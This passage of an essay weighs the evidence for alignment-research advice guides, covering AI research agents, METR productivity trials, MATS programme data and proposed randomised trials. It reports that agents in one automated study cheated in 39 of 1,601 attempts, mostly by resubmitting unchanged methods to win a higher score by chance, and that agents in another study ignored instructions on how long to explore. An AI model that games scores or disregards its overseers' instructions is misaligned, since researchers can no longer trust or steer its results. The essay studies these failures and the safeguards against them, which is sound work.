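Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing. A second attempt at the table question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and agent software, failed in similar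 ways. It did find a real dataset to test on, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

### Agents with a score to improve

The same Claude model did much better when it had a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten familiar problems. One is sycophancy, which includes the caving in the earlier example.

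Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and shared the result with the others. The score combined three to five public tests, and for each test it used the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For example, if the untrained model resists 60% of objections and the trained one resists 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, which favors methods that improve on every test. Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 0.4, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

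For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. When the researchers let agents improve their score on only one test, the gains didn't generalise.

The team also asked 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

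Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see a result and revise their idea. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good, the highest score would exceed the average by about 2.6 standard deviations of measurement noise. With four equally good human ideas, roughly the number per problem, the highest score would exceed the average by about one standard deviation.

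The study is therefore better evidence for making many quick attempts, as Perez recommends, than for the quality of agents' ideas. It also partly contradicts the reader who thought choosing a direction was now the hard part. The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 new runs that started from the human ideas. But people had already set much of the direction by choosing the ten problems and building a set of tests for each.

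Several of the study's safeguards resemble advice in the guides. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper describing its method, data and settings, but no results. The system locked this text so that the agent couldn't revise its reasoning afterwards, and a separate model checked it against the code. The researchers also used the computer's access controls to keep the agents from reaching the held-out data.

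A monitoring system still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which is a simple form of forking paths. None of the 39 became a reported method, though the monitor may have missed other cheating.

The two studies suggest that agents can improve something people already know how to measure, but struggle to decide what evidence would answer a question. But the studies used different standards. Nobody graded the training methods as conference papers, and the agents given open questions might have done well if a person had set them a score to raise. Newer models may also do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

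### Are people faster with AI?

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run the best-known trials of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the early 2025 trial, in which sixteen developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers had expected to be 24% faster and afterwards still believed they had been 20% faster. The slowdown was measured with tools that are now out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant because most advice on working with agents, including the tips above, relies on people's own sense of what saves them time.

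METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks that AI helps with most. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

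METR's latest report (5 November 2026) covers Anthropic. The company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which staff mainly use as an assistant.

Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence. It also reports that the measure of progress covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. All of this concerns how quickly models become more capable, so it is at best indirect evidence about alignment research, where results are often harder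 to verify.

A better test would compare the same researchers with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an experiment would be extremely informative but hard to organise.

### What should change in practice?

Writing code quickly by hand probably deserves less weight than Perez gave it in 2024. The 25% he gave separately to getting ideas to work is harder to dismiss, because it includes finding out why a method failed. The agents given open questions did this badly, even though they could run almost any experiment.

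Agents also weaken Hughes and Perez's case for writing rough code early in a project. If an agent can add logs and tests in a few minutes, the researcher may as well ask for code with all five properties from the start.

Perez advises exhausting prompting before training a model. When an agent writes the code, whether to follow this advice depends more on how long the training run takes. There is less reason to put off a half-hour run, but trying prompting first still makes sense if the run takes all night.

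Precautions against forking paths matter more when an agent runs the experiments. The researcher in the opening example needed a two-week sprint to try 24 combinations, while an agent might try them all in an afternoon and report only the best. She can require a written prediction before each confirmatory run, a count of everything the agent tried, and held-out questions stored where the agent can't read them. These precautions take her very little time, since the agent does most of the writing.

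A researcher should also decide in advance what would make her abandon an idea, such as failure in three training runs on real data. She can't assume that the agent will follow this rule. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how long to explore, and the agents acknowledged the instruction but later ignored it.

There is too little evidence to say whether newcomers should hand implementation to agents from the start. Perez, Nanda and Schulman developed their judgement over years of running their own experiments, and none of these studies followed new researchers to see whether they could develop the same judgement by reviewing an agent's work. A newcomer who runs her first few experiments herself may lose a week or two, but she will have seen some of the ways experiments go wrong before she has to spot them in an agent's report.

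## What shows that following the guides makes research better?

Nobody seems to have compared alignment researchers who follow a guide with similar researchers who don't. Yin and colleagues' grant data, the preregistration studies and Camuffo's start-up trials support parts of the advice indirectly. The direct evidence is mostly what the guide writers report about themselves and the people they supervise, plus some data from programmes that teach the advice.

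### What the authors report

The most specific evidence is in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, which reports that Steinhardt's output rose to a project every four months. But people tend to change their methods after a bad spell, and bad spells often end anyway. Suppose a researcher finishes two projects a year on average, at unpredictable times. Over five years, she has about an 82% chance of going at least twelve months without finishing one. If she adopts a new method at the end of that gap, her output will probably recover even if the method does nothing.

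A researcher who follows a guide also gains experience over the same period. Steinhardt doesn't estimate how much his other changes contributed, so his record can't show how much the method alone achieved. He extrapolates from this one case when he predicts that readers will at least double their productivity.

He estimates that sorting tasks by failure rate makes research two to three times as efficient, but he reports no measurements from real projects to support this. A reader who already starts with quick, risky tasks would gain little from sorting them this way.

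Perez says in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* that his tips have "sped things up", and that most people can do well on his criteria after 6 to 18 months of practice. He doesn't say how he measured either. He also estimates that choosing the quickest test can give at least ten times as much information per unit of time. This is plausible for a single question, since a chat message takes a minute and a training run may take all night. The effect on a whole project is much smaller. If only 30% of the work goes ten times as fast, the project goes 1.37 times as fast.

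His criteria describe what his strong collaborators tend to do, but he also decides which collaborators are strong. A supervisor who values speed will call fast people strong, whether or not their speed leads to better research.

Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, which shows that people can publish regularly while following his process. To show that the process helps, he would also need to report how many of his projects produced nothing and how similar researchers did under other mentors. He claims only that the process has worked for him and others, and warns that it may not generalise.

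Worked examples have a similar weakness. To illustrate Bernstein's advice to test the riskiest assumption first, Miranda uses a paper on emergent abilities in language models and a study of internet trolling. These examples help a student understand the method, but a reader can't tell from them how many projects used it and failed.

*Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* reports spending less effort and getting more done. People can badly misjudge such gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

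### Selected people with good mentors

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). Anyone who gets through that selection would probably do fairly well with any reasonable advice. Nanda selects his trainees through his own separate process, so the papers he supervises don't come from a random sample of newcomers either.

Programme participants also get a mentor, colleagues, a stipend and often computing power along with the advice. Someone who only reads a guide doesn't get meetings with a mentor. Of the summer 2023 participants, 61% told MATS that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. One of Perez's mentees commented under his guide that Perez's collaborators underestimate how useful it is to communicate with him often, and book too few meetings.

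Researchers sometimes deal with selection by comparing people who looked similar when they applied, but here that would leave much of the variation in mentors' ratings unexplained. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application information accounted for 8% to 34% of that variation, depending on the cohort. Much of the rest may come from the project and from how well the mentor and trainee suit each other.

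The ratings also might not show a large improvement in just one skill, such as choosing experiments. Mentors score research execution, domain skill, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission separately, but a single overall impression explains 60–70% of the variation in these scores.

### How many independent opinions are there?

Steinhardt recommended reducing uncertainty "at the fastest possible rate" in 2018. Perez quoted the phrase in 2024 and wrote that most of his guide's ideas centre on it. In 2025 Hughes and Perez started from the 70% weight that Perez gives to getting ideas to work quickly, and recommended tools for doing this. The three guides share a principle but didn't reach it independently, because each later guide took it from the one before, and Perez worked on both later guides.

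The principle then spreads through teaching. LASR Labs, another research training programme, links to Perez's guide in its calls for applications. MAIA assigns several of the guides together and wants its students, some of whom may write future guides, to learn "prioritizing for information gain".

If *n* people's errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average opinion is as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. By this standard formula, seven guides whose errors had an average correlation of 0.5 would be as reliable as 1.75 independent ones, though nobody has measured the real correlation.

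Repeated advice is still some evidence that the advice works. Perez could have noticed during years of his own projects if Steinhardt's principle didn't work, and he and Schulman disagree about switching projects, so the authors don't copy each other on everything. Bernstein reached a similar rule through a different kind of research, although he may not have done so independently, since he teaches at Stanford, where Steinhardt published his essay.

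### Data from the programmes

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a forum post. The rate among all alumni would be about 31% if none of the non-respondents had published, and about 85% if all of them had.

Of the respondents, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 8% said the programme had made it much better. There was no comparison group, so these figures are based on each person's guess about what would have happened otherwise. Many would have done research anyway. When MATS asked participants in winter 2023–24 what they might have done instead, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose independent alignment research with a mentor.

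The alumni in the 2024 survey had also finished the programme by summer 2023, before Perez or Nanda published their guides. The alumni's mentors may have given them similar advice in person, but the survey can't show what effect reading the guides has.

A later survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that their views of what helped them are not a controlled estimate. Respondents most often credited increased research or technical skill (32 mentions). They also credited a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). The 32 who mentioned skill could have gained it from a mentor, from practice or from a guide.

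Publication records don't depend on who answers a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* lists 382 fellows, of whom 215 (56%) had published something since the programme. But comparing cohorts can be misleading. In cohort 6.0, which took part before Nanda's guide came out, 62% have published, compared with 14% in cohort 9.0, which took part afterwards. The guide probably didn't cause this difference, since cohort 6.0 has had about two years to publish and cohort 9.0 about six months.

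Mentors' ratings don't have that problem, and they barely changed, averaging between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0. If the new guides had greatly improved newcomers' research, the ratings might have risen. The lack of a rise is weak evidence against the guides, because mentors may have raised their standards and even the earlier cohort could read Steinhardt and Perez.

LASR Labs and MAIA don't appear to have published any comparison between people who learned this advice and similar people who didn't.

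Postmortems of failed projects can be consistent with the guides' advice without testing it. One founder spent about 18 months trying to build a platform for automated safety research, and the friend who tried it couldn't work out the interface. In the final months, the founder also worked on a benchmark and roughly tripled the system's score in one month. The founder concluded that this work should have come six to ten months earlier, partly because it gave fast feedback. Perez and Nanda would probably agree. But the founder also blames constant fundraising and trying to do three jobs at once, so starting with the benchmark might not have saved the company.

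### A guide as an agent's instructions

A reader of Nanda's first post tried something closer to an experiment, condensing research principles, mainly from that post, into standing instructions for a coding agent. The agent's task was to repeat the emergent misalignment experiment with some of the insecure code examples removed, in as few steps as possible and with no human help beyond a short request. The agent had struggled with older, simpler instructions, but it completed the task with the new ones and was much more efficient, whether it used Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 or Sonnet 3.7.

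The comparison can't isolate the effect of Nanda's advice because the new instructions also contained other changes, and the improvement may have come from ordinary coding guidance. The reader also kept revising the instructions until the agent did well on this one task, which is like reporting a score on the examples used for tuning. The agent was repeating an experiment with a known procedure, so the task hardly tested advice on choosing a question or abandoning a bad one. The reader acknowledged that the instructions needed proper testing and didn't cover brand-new research.

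A better version would be fairly easy to run because Chen and colleagues have already built ten alignment problems with scores and held-out tests. A researcher could randomly give each new agent the principles from a guide, general coding advice of the same length, or neither. None of the problems should have been used in writing the instructions. She would need about 63 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

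She should also record whether the agents follow the advice, because those Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored instructions about how long to explore. A positive result would be useful to people who work with agents. It would be weaker evidence about human newcomers, who make different mistakes and may already do some of what the guides recommend.

### A trial with people

A trial could run inside an existing programme, where everyone already has a mentor and a stipend. At the start, half the participants would attend a two-day workshop on ordering the parts of a project by failure rate, measuring a baseline before building anything, keeping held-out data, and deciding in writing every two weeks whether to continue, change or stop. They would then fill in a short weekly checklist. The other half would attend a two-day workshop on software tools and fill in a weekly progress form, so that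 both groups receive equal attention.

The organisers should randomly assign each mentor and their trainees to the same group, because a mentor with trainees in both groups would pass the advice between them. MATS has roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort, so this would still leave plenty of teams. Participants could still share the advice between groups, since the organisers can't stop them from talking to each other. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers provided a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part.

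A study's main outcome could reasonably be the number of questions each person settles in a year. A question would count as settled, whether the answer is positive or negative, if an outside researcher who doesn't know which group the person was in can reproduce the main result on new data. Publications would be easier to count, but counting them would give no credit to a researcher who quickly and correctly drops a bad idea.

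Expert ratings of quality would be too noisy to serve as a trial's main outcome. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to judge research proposals. Two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, but only among judgements the researchers felt strongly confident about. Finished research may be easier to judge than a proposal, but a trial would still have to include the projects its judges were unsure about.

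MATS also has a test of research taste, which could be a secondary measure that takes little effort to use. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that applicants whom mentors later ranked outscored those they didn't rank about 63% of the time. This shows some agreement between the scores and mentors' choices, but not that high scorers go on to do better research.

The number of participants needed depends heavily on how much the advice helps. If participants settle an average of *a* questions a year in the comparison group and *b* in the trained group, each group needs about 7.85 × (*a* + *b*)/(*b* − *a*)² people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. This assumes that counts vary only by chance around each group's average.

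| Questions settled per person in a year | Increase | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 compared with 2 | 100% | 24 |
| 1 compared with 1.5 | 50% | 79 |
| 1 compared with 1.25 | 25% | 283 |

Differences in people's ability also add variation. If they doubled the variance, testing Steinhardt's prediction of a doubling would take 48 people per group, or 96 in total, which is fewer than one MATS cohort. Detecting a 25% improvement, which would still be well worth having, would take more than 1,100 people.

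Because the guides are public, some of the comparison group will already follow them. If 40% do, and the advice doubles output, the comparison group would average 1.4 questions instead of 1. The trained group would appear only 43% more productive, and the trial would need about 75 people per group before allowing for differences in ability. The organisers should therefore ask about everyone's research habits at the start.

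A shorter trial could look at decisions to stop. Organisers could train a flaw into half of a set of small models and give participants a week to decide whether a particular model has it. The organisers would know which suspicions should be dropped, whereas Camuffo's trials couldn't establish which start-up ideas should be. Detecting a rise in correct verdicts from 60% to 75% would take about 152 verdicts per group. That is 38 people per group with four models each, or somewhat more because some people will be consistently better than others.
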